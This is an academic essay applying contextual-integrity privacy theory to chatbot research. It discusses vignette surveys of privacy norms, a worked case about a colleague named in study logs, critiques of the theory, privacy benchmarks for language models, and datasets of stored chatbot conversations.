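Critics of contextual integrity can point to the difficulty of deciding which context and norms apply as a flaw in the theory. Contexts overlap, people dispute their purposes, and their norms differ between cultures. In one country a worker may have to give a medical reason for leaving early, while in another a manager who asked for one would be prying. An analyst could therefore choose whichever context gives the verdict she wants.

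*CIMemories* shows how often the answer is unclear. To decide which facts were appropriate, Mireshghallah and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each case from the standpoint of people with strong, moderate and weak concerns about privacy, and kept only unanimous verdicts. For an average task, about 7 of the 147 facts were judged necessary and 84 inappropriate. About 56 had no clear verdict, even though the same model made all three judgments.

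Nissenbaum accepts most of the facts behind the objection. She did not invent contexts or draw their boundaries, and people navigate them every day, even in a teaching hospital. She leaves disagreement about a context's purpose to the theory's later, moral steps, and she expects norms to vary between cultures.

This reply is a good answer to the charge that vagueness makes the theory useless. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable", and most people can still tell a clinic from a shop. The reply is weaker for chatbots, because people learn to recognize everyday contexts through long practice, and nobody has had that much practice with chatbots. It also does little to stop an analyst from picking a context to suit her conclusion, which is a reason to require her to write down the alternatives.

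### Recording an uncertain choice

A team can first list the plausible contexts, then judge the flow under each one. Its record for the panic attack message might look like this, with a last row for a more serious message.

| Flow | Health care | Customer service | Friendship | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the message so the conversation can continue | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
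| The chatbot, unasked, puts the panic attack in an email to her manager | Departs | Departs | Departs | No |
| Staff read the message to repair a fault | Fits if they must keep it confidential | Fits | Departs | Yes |
| The provider trains a new model on the message | Departs unless she agreed to this use | Disputed | Departs | Yes |
| Someone calls for help when she writes that she is in danger | Expected | Not expected | Expected | Yes |

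The team should note its reasons for each entry, such as what the participant had asked for and how the chatbot had introduced itself. It should do this for each stretch of conversation, since the role can change between messages. Two people can fill in the table separately and record where they differ. If the study recruits in several countries, each country may need its own table.

If every context leads to the same verdict, the team doesn't need to decide which one applies. If the verdicts differ, the team can sometimes remove the information flow. For example, switching off training makes the fourth row irrelevant if the provider honours the setting. For the third row, the team might survey people like the participants about what they expect. If the disagreement remains, the team should tell the ethics board which assumption its conclusion depends on, such as that the conversation counts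 as customer service. The board has to decide even the unclear cases, which Mireshghallah and colleagues could leave out of their scores.

The strictest norm is not always the safest. In the last row, the rule that allows the least sharing would leave a person in danger without help. The team has to decide before the study starts who will read such a message, how soon, and whom they will call.

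## Measuring what people find appropriate

When the possible contexts lead to different verdicts, as they did for staff who read the panic attack message to repair a fault, a research team can ask people like its participants what they would accept. Researchers who use contextual integrity often do this with a factorial vignette survey. They ask people to rate short scenarios whose details vary at random, then estimate how much each detail changes the ratings. A question like "Do you mind if someone reads your chats?" would be too vague, because it leaves most of the five parameters open.

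### How a factorial vignette survey works

A single question about a doctor who sells records to a marketing company can't show whether people object to the company or to the sale. A vignette survey separates the two by combining recipients and conditions in every possible way. Some respondents read about a sale to another doctor, and others read about a marketing company that gets the records with the patient's consent.

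The researchers first choose which parameters to vary and write a few values, called levels, for each. They then put the levels into a template. The team planning the stress study might use this one:

> [An engineer at the chatbot company / A worker at an outside firm / A university researcher] read your conversations about work in order to [repair a fault / train a new AI model]. The company [told you / did not tell you] beforehand.

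Three readers, two purposes and two kinds of notice make 12 scenarios, so each respondent could rate them all. Larger designs have thousands of scenarios, and each person rates a random selection. Some combinations may never appear, but every level appears many times, with a wide mix of other details. The choice of levels limits what researchers can learn from the survey. If the template offers "a hospital", the answers won't show what people think about their own doctor.

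Respondents usually rate each scenario on a sliding scale, for instance from 0 to 100. Some people give low ratings to almost everything and others are generous, so the researchers fit a mixed model, which separates these habits from the effects of the details:

```
rating = baseline + effects of changed details + person + remainder
```

The baseline is the average rating predicted for one reference scenario, such as an engineer repairing a fault after the company has told the user. Each other level adds or subtracts a number of points, called its effect. The person term is how far above or below average a respondent tends to rate, and the remainder is the part of a rating that the model doesn't account for. Suppose the baseline is 55, an outside worker subtracts 6 points and the lack of notice subtracts 10. The model then predicts an average rating of 39 for an outside worker who repairs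 a fault without notice, and a rating of 24 from a respondent who usually rates 15 points below average.

Each estimated effect comes with a standard error, which measures its uncertainty. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

Contextual integrity suggests that the effect of one detail may depend on the others in the scenario. A nurse may be an appropriate recipient when the purpose is treatment but not when it is advertising. The simple model assumes that each detail has the same effect in every scenario, so capturing this difference requires an interaction, an extra term for a particular combination of levels. The number of possible interactions grows quickly, and each one needs enough ratings of its own.

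### The surveys that established the method

Social scientists were already using vignettes in the 1970s. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used them to test two older ways of measuring privacy attitudes. One asks people how sensitive they find various kinds of information. The other, devised by Alan Westin, sorts people into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". Martin and Nissenbaum had 569 people rate how well a series of scenarios met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the information and how they used it. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) gave AI models the same kind of scenario, in which information of some type is "collected by" some actor "in order to" do something with it.

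Ratings of sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and how it was used, and much less on respondents' Westin categories. Even the "unconcerned" said on average that the scenarios did not meet their expectations, and Martin and Nissenbaum found that people in all three categories broadly agreed on what counts as a violation. One would expect this agreement if people were applying shared norms. However, the averages also depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote, and a survey with many objectionable uses would make even unconcerned respondents look concerned.

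Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton applied the method to research ethics in 2021. They asked 350 American Facebook users to rate 35 scenarios each, in which researchers collected their Facebook data. Whether the researchers told people about the study had the largest effect. Compared with telling users afterwards, asking for consent beforehand raised the appropriateness rating by 2.6 points out of 100, and never telling them lowered it by 1.8. Participants rated scenarios involving posts about sex 2.6 points lower than those involving posts about food, and scenarios with gender studies researchers 1.9 points lower than those with health researchers. The purpose of the research affected how concerned people were.

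Whether humans or computers analysed the posts made no detectable difference, although it had mattered to Twitter users when the earlier survey asked them about it directly. A direct question draws attention to a detail that people may pass over in a full scenario. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak later ran three more vignette surveys, on dating apps, Instagram and Reddit.

### What ChatGPT users found appropriate

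The closest evidence for a chatbot study comes from Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and showed each 30 scenarios in which somebody had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. Respondents rated how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them, producing 9,000 ratings on each scale.

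The scenarios varied in seven details, giving 7 × 3 × 8 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 10,080 possible combinations. The table shows the largest effect of each detail on appropriateness, relative to the baseline.

| Detail | Levels | Largest effect, in points | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, such as a hospital, insurer or big tech company | 7 | +1.3 (big tech company) | No |
| Recipient's location | 3 | Misprinted | Reported as no |
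| Purpose, such as advertising or studying AI's risks | 8 | −1.4 (fighting terrorism) | No |
| Which conversations | 5 | −1.5 (social life and relationships) | No |
| Consent | 3 | −4.2 (not informed) | Yes |
| Anonymity | 2 | −1.4 (not anonymised) | Yes |
| Identifying details | 2 | −2.0 (not removed) | Yes |

In the baseline scenario, a hospital in the United States received all of the user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI. The user was asked for consent, and the conversations were anonymised and stripped of identifying details. The model predicts an appropriateness rating of 41.4, which is somewhat inappropriate, since 50 was the neutral point. Without the three safeguards, the predicted rating falls to 41.38 − 4.15 − 1.36 − 2.03 = 33.8, and predicted concern rises from 62.4 to 68.2.

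Together, the safeguards moved the rating by less than eight points, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 31, so most of the variation came from something else. Also, a detectable effect isn't necessarily larger than an undetectable one. Mentioning the fight against terrorism lowered the appropriateness rating by as much as a lack of anonymity did, but the estimate for anonymity is more precise because half of the scenarios lacked anonymity and only about one in eight mentioned terrorism.

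Telling people about the collection rated almost as well as asking for their consent, and the 0.4-point difference was well within the margin of error. This result doesn't show that a notice can replace a consent form, because the scenario described only a request for the user's consent, not whether the user agreed.

The published results contain some errors. For appropriateness, the figures for China and the European Union, including the standard errors, are identical to those for a big tech company and a university computer scientist, in both the published paper and the preprint. The repeated standard errors also look too large for a detail with only three levels. They are above 1, while those for consent, which also has three levels, are near 0.75. The location figures for concern are different and show no detectable effect, so the conclusion about location may well be right, but the printed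 numbers are not enough to confirm it for appropriateness.

The evidence that anonymity has an effect is also weaker than it looks. The printed p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if none existed, is below 0.001, but the other figures in that row imply about 0.02. On the concern scale, anonymity narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for consent is stronger because the effect is clear on both scales. Tran and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can rerun the model.

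### Why the recipient seemed not to matter

If ChatGPT users really don't care whether a hospital or an insurer gets their conversations, that is a problem for contextual integrity, which makes the recipient part of every norm.

The survey was large enough to rule out a big average difference. Respondents rated an insurer 0.3 points higher than a hospital, with a standard error of 1.1, so the true difference probably lies between 2 points lower and 2.5 points higher. The survey could have missed smaller differences. The Facebook survey detected a 1.9-point gap between gender studies and health researchers, but the estimates in this survey were less precise, so a gap of that size would not have been detectable.

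An average difference near zero can also result from large differences that cancel out. People may prefer a hospital to a tech company when the purpose is to assess mental health, but be more shocked by the hospital than the tech company when the purpose is to personalise advertising. Tran and colleagues tested whether people's general privacy attitudes changed the effects of consent and location, but did not test whether the effect of the recipient depended on the purpose. That would be the most useful thing to check in the released data. Each of the 56 pairs of recipient and purpose has about 160 ratings, which should be enough to reveal a large gap.

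The scenarios also gave respondents little reason to distinguish between recipients. A hospital is an appropriate recipient of a diagnosis because it treats the patient, but a hospital that obtains a stranger's chats to fight terrorism has no such role, and respondents may have seen it as another outsider. Each scenario omitted who had shared the conversations and how the recipient knew the user, if at all.

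Fatigue may have contributed. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario. The survey then took notably longer and people liked it less, so the researchers dropped the requirement. The template also put the recipient, location and purpose in its first sentence, while consent, anonymity and identifying details each had its own sentence at the end. Someone who skipped to the last few lines would have produced the published pattern. The Facebook survey, which was also long, still detected some differences between researchers and kinds of post, so fatigue is unlikely to explain everything. A later survey could test this by shuffling the sentences.

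General distrust is another possible explanation. On average, respondents disagreed that their chats would stay private, and anyone who rated all sharing near zero would have shrunk every difference between recipients. But the same respondents distinguished between uses when the questions were simpler. On a scale where 50 was neutral, their average willingness to let chatbots use their chat history was 62.9 for more personalised answers, 47.7 for improving search results and 26.6 for making their social media posts more popular. Those questions measured willingness and offered different benefits, so they don't isolate the effect of the recipient, but they do show that respondents cared about where their conversations went and why.

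Finally, users may hold a real norm that nobody outside the conversation should get information from it. A priest who repeats a confession breaks his duty whether he tells the police or a newspaper. Such a norm would fit contextual integrity, because the provider would still differ from everyone else. But permission should then make a large difference, and the scenarios never say that permission was given.

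The most likely explanations seem to be that opposite effects cancelled out and that the descriptions gave too little detail, because in the theory a recipient's role depends on the context. Until somebody tests these explanations, a research team should not use the survey to argue that participants won't care who reads their logs.

### Newer surveys

Recipients did matter in a study of connected heart monitors that Hassan and Bashir presented at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity. In survey-based interviews, they asked people about sharing routine readings and sudden abnormalities. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, the receiver's identity was particularly important, and participants judged sharing with clinicians, relatives, device makers and insurers differently. Each of these recipients has a recognisable relation to a heart patient, so the result supports the view that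 the ChatGPT scenarios described their recipients in too little detail. It could also mean that people have firmer expectations about medical devices than about chatbots.

Shore Ingber and Andalibi surveyed 598 people about AI outputs. They varied whether the outputs were about the present or the future, and whether the recipients were advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. They had trouble giving the outputs a clear purpose, so they described all of them as serving the public interest. Because the stated purpose was always the same, it doesn't interfere with the comparison of recipients, but the results may not carry over to commercial uses.

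Gumusel and Sanfilippo surveyed 500 people about 96 scenarios involving language models. They were testing the idea, from Gumusel's *Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions* (2025), that a privacy decision has several possible outcomes whose likelihood depends on the person and the circumstances. Perceived appropriateness was the strongest driver of people's privacy evaluations, as Nissenbaum would expect, though the questions about appropriateness and privacy may measure nearly the same thing. Answers also varied substantially between people and contexts. They ran more than 1.2 million simulations from their model, which help show its uncertainty but add no new respondents.

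In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg surveyed 157 people about joining studies in which they would talk with a language model. Each person read 12 invitations from a pool of 864. On average, respondents were willing to join 61% of the studies. Anonymity and further consent made them more willing, while longer data storage and wider access to the data made them less willing. They were no less willing when the model came from OpenAI than when it came from a US government science agency.

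Surprisingly, people were more willing to join if the researchers might use their data to improve the model. The invitation described this as making the model's answers more accurate or better suited to the participant, while the ChatGPT survey mentioned only "training future AI models". A team that tests its consent form should use the wording that participants will see.

### Why ratings are not yet norms

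A rating may reflect only a person's preference. For example, a student may wish that her teacher didn't know her grades and still think it appropriate that he does. The survey item "This is an appropriate use of my data" comes close to measuring a norm, while "This would concern me" measures a feeling and "Would you take part?" measures a choice that also depends on pay and curiosity. The phrase "meets my privacy expectations" is ambiguous, because a user may expect a company to sell her chats and still think it has no right to.

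An average can also hide disagreement. A mean rating of 40 could come from a population that mildly disapproves, or from one in which half the people rate a use at 5 and the other half at 75. Only the first population has anything like a shared norm. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (2025), 169 people specified what they would disclose in 61 everyday scenarios. The roles of the people communicating affected how much detail participants accepted, and participants agreed with each other less when an AI system shared the information for them. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of ratings as well as the mean.

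People may also accept a practice because they can't avoid it. Chanenson and Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students about educational software, and most were comfortable with the collection of academic data. But Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider note that the students often had no choice about using the software, so some of this acceptance may be compliance. The same problem could affect a survey of employees whose company requires them to use a chatbot.

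Shore Ingber and Andalibi found, contrary to their expectation, that people who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated the sharing of AI outputs as less appropriate. Resigned people may stop protecting their data without approving of what happens to it, in which case a survey can reveal disapproval that their behaviour doesn't show.

This bears on the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In the ChatGPT survey, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 27% mental health. Sceptics conclude from such figures that people don't value privacy very much. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that general survey questions leave out the details that people's actions respond to. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has accepted a flow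 of information from herself to the chatbot in return for an answer, but not a later flow to an advertiser. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* likewise warns that people's market behaviour may not show that they approve of a company's conduct.

This reply explains much of the gap but not all of it. Many respondents doubted that their chats would stay private and used ChatGPT anyway. They may have needed the help, thought the risk small, or rated privacy more highly in the survey than they do in daily life. The survey can't distinguish these reasons. Even a norm that nearly everyone holds may be a bad one, and the later steps of Nissenbaum's procedure address that question.

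### When a survey is worth its cost

A survey before a study is worth running if its result could change the plan. The team planning the stress study may need one if the only suitable provider lets its staff or contractors read some conversations and the team doesn't know whether workers would accept that.

The 12-scenario template given earlier would be enough. The respondents should be employed people who use chatbots, like the eventual participants. The team can shuffle the order of the scenarios and check whether the effect of the reader depends on the purpose. It should also ask five or six people to explain their ratings aloud, since they may be imagining something the scenario doesn't mention.

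A small survey can detect only fairly large effects. If 100 people rated 10 scenarios each and their answers varied as much as those of the ChatGPT users, the estimated effect of notice would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. The survey would easily detect a 10-point difference but would probably miss one as small as the effect of anonymity. Alzughbi and colleagues paid respondents about $15 an hour. At that rate, a six-minute survey of 100 people costs roughly $150 plus the recruitment site's fee. The researchers kept only 157 of their 196 respondents after checking for careless answers, so a team should recruit extra people. Writing the scenarios, getting approval from the ethics board and analysing the answers will probably cost more than the payments.

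Simulating the respondents with an AI model would be cheaper still. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models the backgrounds and privacy attitudes of 1,000 real people from five surveys, then asked the models to predict those people's answers about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, and the models did worst with people who were very experienced with AI or chatbots. A model could in principle predict a group's average correctly even if it gets individuals wrong, and newer models may do better. But chatbot studies are most likely to recruit experienced users, so simulated answers are better suited to testing a questionnaire's wording than to replacing the questionnaire.

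Before looking at any answers, the team should write down what it will do with them. It might decide, for example, that if more than a quarter of respondents rate reading by contractors below the midpoint, it will run the chatbot on the university's own servers. Without such a rule, the team could easily read almost any result as support for the provider it had already chosen. Whatever the result, each participant still needs to learn who may read her messages and decide for herself.

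## Judging a flow that breaks a norm or has none

Once a team finds that a flow departs from a norm, or that no norm covers it, Nissenbaum's procedure turns from description to evaluation. Survey ratings can inform this part but can't decide it. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes three levels of evaluation:

1. Interests: who gains from the flow, who loses, and whether anyone gains power over someone else.
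2. Moral and political values: whether that division of gains and losses is fair, and how the flow affects autonomy, equal treatment and democracy.
3. The ends of the context: whether the flow helps or hinders what the context is for.

The first level resembles the cost-benefit analysis common in public policy. Nissenbaum thinks the third sets her theory apart from many others. Her example is the secret ballot, which protects individual voters from intimidation and retribution. It also serves the purpose of an election, because democracy depends on citizens' own preferences, and frightened voters may vote as someone else wants.

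### A remark about a colleague

In the third week of the stress study, a participant types, "Dan had vodka in his water bottle again, so I did his stocktake as well as mine." The provider sends her log to the university on Friday, and the researchers keep the remark. Dan is a mentioned person who doesn't know the study exists.

People often complain about colleagues to a partner or friend and expect the listener to keep the story private. Here a company and a university both store it under Dan's name, which is at least a prima facie violation. The team can't avoid the problem by recruiting more discreet participants. Kumar and colleagues quote a similar point from King's study of consumer genetic tests, where many privacy risks arise because one person's data are connected to other people's. A participant who describes her working week reveals something about Dan, just as a woman who sends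 in her saliva reveals something about her brother.

The team can keep the sentence as she typed it, mask it or delete it. A masked version might read, "A colleague had been drinking at work again, so I did his work as well as mine."

At the level of interests, Dan has the most to lose. He could lose his job if the remark reached his employer, and he gains nothing from the study. The participant also has something to lose, since she has been covering for him. The team wants to know why her week was stressful, and they can learn this almost as well from the masked sentence as from the original. Deletion would protect Dan better, because masking can fail. If the rest of the log contains references to a small warehouse and the only other person on the night shift, anyone who works there will recognise him without his name. Neither option removes the remark from the provider's copy.

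At the level of values, the arrangement is unfair to Dan because he bears a risk for a study he never agreed to join. He also can't correct the record if the participant is wrong about what was in the bottle. But asking for his consent would reveal what she said about him, and a general rule that everyone mentioned must consent would let managers veto research into bad management. The participant should also be free to describe Dan's drinking, since it is part of her week. One remark hardly affects democracy, but public debate about working conditions needs studies in which workers can speak about their managers.

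The third level concerns the purpose of research, which is to produce reliable knowledge. Research also depends on people's willingness to talk. If the team deleted every remark about other people from its sixty logs, workload would appear to have caused a good deal of stress that came from colleagues and managers. But if workers learned that a university kept a file of named drinkers, they would have reason to refuse the next study, or to resent colleagues who joined it.

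Masking is therefore the best choice for this remark. A researcher should replace names and recognisable details before sending the log to the company that runs the second model, then destroy the unmasked copy. The researcher can delete remarks with no bearing on stress, such as whom Dan is dating. The public data set needs only a code such as "covered for a colleague". The team should also ask participants beforehand to leave out names. This is the only one of these measures that reduces what the provider receives. If several participants work in the same warehouse, they may recognise one another's stories even after masking, so deleting the remark is safer.

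### The presumption in favour of established norms

In this example, the team had to justify keeping Dan's name, but nobody had to justify the ordinary expectation that such complaints stay private. Nissenbaum builds this imbalance into her theory. She lets the established norm prevail unless the evaluation favours the new practice, because she thinks a norm usually reflects a settlement among people with different interests. She claims only that flows under such a norm are appropriate, not that they are the best possible.

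Critics object that this makes the theory conservative. Kumar and colleagues discuss McDonald and Forte's argument that privileged people have the most say in setting norms. Prégent (2025), in *Why You Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, cites van de Poel's worry that the theory could justify technologies that follow established norms and reinforce old injustices. Prégent also cites Austin's argument that a theory based on a society's norms can't explain what is wrong with public surveillance once that society has become used to it.

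Nissenbaum replies that the three levels can overturn the presumption, and that without them her theory could not criticise a bad norm. She notes that some old patterns became established only because earlier technology allowed nothing better. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, which may justify sending health data to public agencies even if people would normally object. They recall that Nissenbaum criticised Apple and Google for citing privacy when they resisted working with health agencies on coronavirus tracking. She called such uses of privacy a "flamboyant smokescreen". Critics also say that norms merely serve the powerful, and Nissenbaum replies that she hopes her evaluation will expose "the tyranny of convention" as well as any other method would.

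Her reply works when a new practice breaks a bad norm, because the break triggers the evaluation, but it works less well when the practice follows the norm. Suppose a firm has read its employees' email for twenty years and starts reading their chats with an AI assistant. Everyone there expects this, and Kumar and colleagues say that researchers who find no departure from the norms may not need the remaining steps. The new practice would then pass without anyone asking whether the norm was fair. A company can also shift a norm in steps too small to provoke complaints.

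The theory allows a research team to evaluate a flow that fits its norms, and Nissenbaum's fourth claim is that the norms themselves can be judged. The team should go on to the three levels of evaluation whenever the recipient has power over the subject, as Dan's employer has over Dan. To guard against gradual change, it can compare a practice with the norms of ten years ago as well as last year's.

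### When there is no norm to favour

The presumption doesn't help when no norm exists. Nissenbaum wrote in 2015 that explicit norms probably cover only a fraction of the information flows in daily life. Many new flows disturb people because they were previously impossible, not because they break a rule. The stress study could easily produce such a flow. After reading four weeks of the participant's messages, the second model might infer that Dan is dependent on alcohol. Dan has never interacted with the model, and no established norm covers what a model may infer about someone from a colleague's complaints.

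The team could borrow a norm from another context. A norm from medicine would rule out the inference, because a diagnosis normally follows an examination, while one from friendship would allow it, because friends often speculate about each other's drinking. Prégent argues that this kind of borrowing is illegitimate because, under the theory, norms get their authority from the context in which they developed. Nissenbaum had judged search engines by the confidentiality that librarians promise their readers. Prégent points out that newspapers and television are also public sources of information, and that someone who chose them for comparison would have found nothing wrong with tracking people's searches. Even within libraries, an analyst could have chosen the Patriot Act, which gave the US government access to library records, instead of the librarians' own code.

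Prégent gives three reasons why the later, moral steps don't solve the problem:

- An analyst who borrows a lenient norm will find no departure, so the practice never reaches those steps.
- Analysts who do reach them will disagree about what the context values.
- Some technologies change the values themselves, leaving nothing stable to judge by until the change is over. Prégent's examples of such "socially disruptive" technologies include the contraceptive pill, the atomic bomb and the World Wide Web.

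The first objection has a fairly simple answer. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that an evaluator doesn't need to compare a flow with an earlier practice, and can map the flow and go straight to interests, values and ends. In Zimmer's version of the sixth step, "incomplete normative structures" may also signal a violation, so a missing norm can start the evaluation as a broken one does. The third objection seems too strong for a four-week study. Dan will still want to keep his job, and researchers will still need participants who tell the truth, though chatbots may well change how people feel about confiding in machines. The disagreement about values is harder to answer.

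It matters little for the inference about Dan, because all three levels count against the inference. A label like "alcohol dependent" could harm him more than the original remark, he can't contest it, and a study of the participant's stress doesn't need it. The team should instruct the model to make no inferences about people whom participants mention. Other cases will leave doubt, and without an established norm the theory has no rule for who must prove their case. In research, it is reasonable to place that burden on the team, because the team creates the flow and could choose not to.

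### Weighing values or listing them

Nissenbaum doesn't rank the values at the second level or give a rule for adding them up, but she claims that the third level can settle conflicts between them. If one pattern of flow supports freedom and another supports security, the facts and the purposes of the context may show which should prevail. This works for medical records, since a rule that frightens patients away from doctors defeats the purpose of medicine.

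Now suppose that Dan drives a forklift. His interest in keeping his job conflicts with his colleagues' interest in being safe at work. The purposes of research favour silence, because participants will stop confiding in the team if it reports what they say. The purposes of a workplace include preventing injuries, which favours a warning. The third level gives one answer for each context, and the theory has no rule for choosing between contexts. The team has to choose, preferably before recruiting, and tell participants in the consent form what it will do if it learns of a serious danger.

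People can also dispute the purposes of a single context. Nissenbaum describes the purposes of health care as relieving suffering and curing illness. Prégent replies that someone observing how the American system runs could say it values efficiency and getting drugs to market quickly. Prégent also cites Rule's conclusion that such evaluations are more likely to offer "friendly persuasion" than uniquely right answers.

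Rule is probably right, but the same is true of most ethical review. An ethics board has no scale for comparing a participant's distress with the value of a finding. The theory still does more than list values, because its third level limits which reasons carry weight. A provider's profit from training on Dan's story counts among the interests at the first level, but it doesn't serve the purposes of research, so the team has little reason to accept a risk to Dan for that profit.

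Sophia Wushanley questioned the idea of appropriate flow at the 2026 symposium on contextual integrity. Under Nissenbaum's definition of privacy, a doctor who rightly reports an infection to health officials has not traded the patient's privacy for public safety. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary, Wushanley suggested accepting that privacy often restricts information, and balancing it against other values such as justice, liberty and public health. On that view, the patient loses some privacy, but the loss may be justified. Audience members objected that the absence of a flow isn't privacy in itself, because privacy concerns rights and legitimate barriers to access.

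The two views will usually recommend the same action, but they differ about what the team still owes Dan after masking the remark. If masking makes the flow appropriate, Nissenbaum's definition implies that he has lost no privacy. On Wushanley's view he has lost a little, because a researcher read about his drinking on Friday, so the team still has a reason to look for ways to read less. Wushanley's account makes that small loss easier to notice, while Nissenbaum's has the advantage of not treating every useful disclosure as a loss of privacy.

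### Tests of language models that stop before the evaluation

Researchers who build tests for AI models usually leave out this part of the theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works: *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, *GoldCoin*, Privacy Checklist, AirGap, PrivacyLens, CI-Bench, and papers by Hartmann, Ngong and Ghalebikesabi, each with colleagues. Some test models, and others present systems meant to protect users. The table follows Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's account.

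| Work | Main concern | What stands in for norms |
|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* | Leaks of private information | Survey ratings |
| *GoldCoin* | Breaches of privacy law | Statutes such as HIPAA |
| Privacy Checklist | Breaches of privacy law | HIPAA |
| PrivacyLens | Leaks through an AI agent's actions | Laws, research papers and crowdsourced answers |
| AirGap | An agent sharing more than its task requires | Instructions such as "share minimal information" |
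| Ngong and colleagues | Needless sensitive details in users' prompts | General instructions of the same kind |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Private details that one model sends to another | A list of private data types |
| Ghalebikesabi and colleagues | An agent telling outsiders things irrelevant to its task | Ratings by eight people |
| CI-Bench | Whether a model can judge that a flow is appropriate | Judgments by some of the researchers |

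Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine papers. Seven specified all five parameters, so most used the descriptive vocabulary correctly. But all nine used a substitute for norms, and none mentioned Nissenbaum's procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate.

The criticism is fair as a warning about what the scores mean. A model that does well on a test based on HIPAA has shown that it can apply HIPAA, but a legal act may still violate privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu give the example of photographing a stranger on a train. Survey ratings may record preferences rather than norms. A test that counts only leaks would give a perfect score to a model that never shared any information, even when a user in danger needed it to call for help. The newer *CIMemories* test avoids this problem by scoring completeness as well as violations.

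It is less fair as a criticism of how the studies were designed. Laws, ratings and researchers' own judgments all count as substitutes, which leaves little that a test could use as an answer key. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would like academics, officials and people from industry to work out norms together, which would probably produce a better key but take much longer. AirGap, CI-Bench and the paper by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues deliberately left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope, which is reasonable for a technical paper. The substitutes also often give the right answer. For example, an assistant that books a restaurant table should leave out the user's diagnosis, whether its instructions mention norms or only tell it to share as little as possible. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework are useful for such purposes, provided that researchers say they were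 inspired by the theory and don't claim to have measured privacy as the theory defines it.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that a model's answer about a flow may change when someone rephrases the question or reorders the possible answers. Some of the studies averaged repeated answers to the same prompt, but none tested whether rephrasing or reordering changed the answers. If the stress team wants a model to decide which remarks about mentioned persons to mask, the team should ask about each remark in several wordings and send a researcher any remark on which the answers differ.

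### Expectations that an organisation has shaped

An evaluation can also go wrong if someone has manufactured the norm it starts from. Suppose a provider spends a year telling users that their stories "help everyone feel better at work". Users may come to expect the provider to train its models on those stories, including colleagues' names, and would then rate the practice as appropriate in a survey. Apthorpe warned about this "context gaming" at the 2026 symposium.

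Apthorpe proposed testing whether a flow is necessary as well as whether it follows norms. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. The provider doesn't need to train on Dan's name to answer the participant's question, so the practice fails the test of necessity even if users have learned to expect it and it passes the test of norms.

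The test of necessity has a different weakness, because an organisation can define its purpose too broadly. If the stress team described its purpose as "mapping the social causes of stress", it could claim to need Dan's name to connect what several participants said about him. This would fail the test of norms, because hardly anyone at the warehouse would expect a university to compile a file on Dan. Apthorpe used Discord's age checks and Meta's AI-driven personalisation of advertising to show how the two tests can give different results.

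Nissenbaum refuses to equate privacy with data minimisation. Apthorpe's proposal is compatible with her view because it adds necessity as a separate check without changing her definition. When the two tests disagree, the team should ask who shaped the expectation and who stated the purpose. If the provider did both, even agreement between the tests is weak evidence, and the team should ask again what Dan could lose.

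## Worked case: research on stored conversations

The stress study creates its own conversations, but researchers can also study conversations that people had with chatbots for their own reasons, sometimes years earlier. These logs show what people type when nobody has set them a task, and one archive can hold more than a million conversations. Researchers usually can't reach the people who wrote them, so whether the research is ethical depends heavily on the terms under which those people used the chatbot.

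### Where the logs come from

Many of these studies use an archive called WildChat. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers ran two free chatbots, built on OpenAI's models, on Hugging Face. Users didn't need an account, but they first had to accept an agreement that let the researchers collect their messages, the replies and technical details of their device and connection. The agreement also let the researchers use the data for research and product development, publish it and share it with third parties. A second screen then asked users to confirm "that my data may be published or shared". The archive holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, dating from April 2023 to May 2024.

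Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models and compare them side by side. Users gave permission by accepting the site's terms of use and were not asked separately about publication. Most were researchers and hobbyists who wanted to test models, so they may have understood the arrangement better than ordinary customers would.

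The ShareGPT dataset came from ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share on a website. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how researchers collected these conversations through the site's public API and used them to train a model called Vicuna. Someone who posts a funny exchange has chosen to let others read it but may not have thought about model training. According to Tran and colleagues, the dataset was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying details.

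In August 2025 researchers discovered that people could find some ChatGPT conversations through Google because users had made them public by mistake. Tran and colleagues report that the conversations exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories.

Other researchers pay for logs. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that 2,626 Americans sold through a company called Measure Protocol. These people knew they were contributing to research and could decline.

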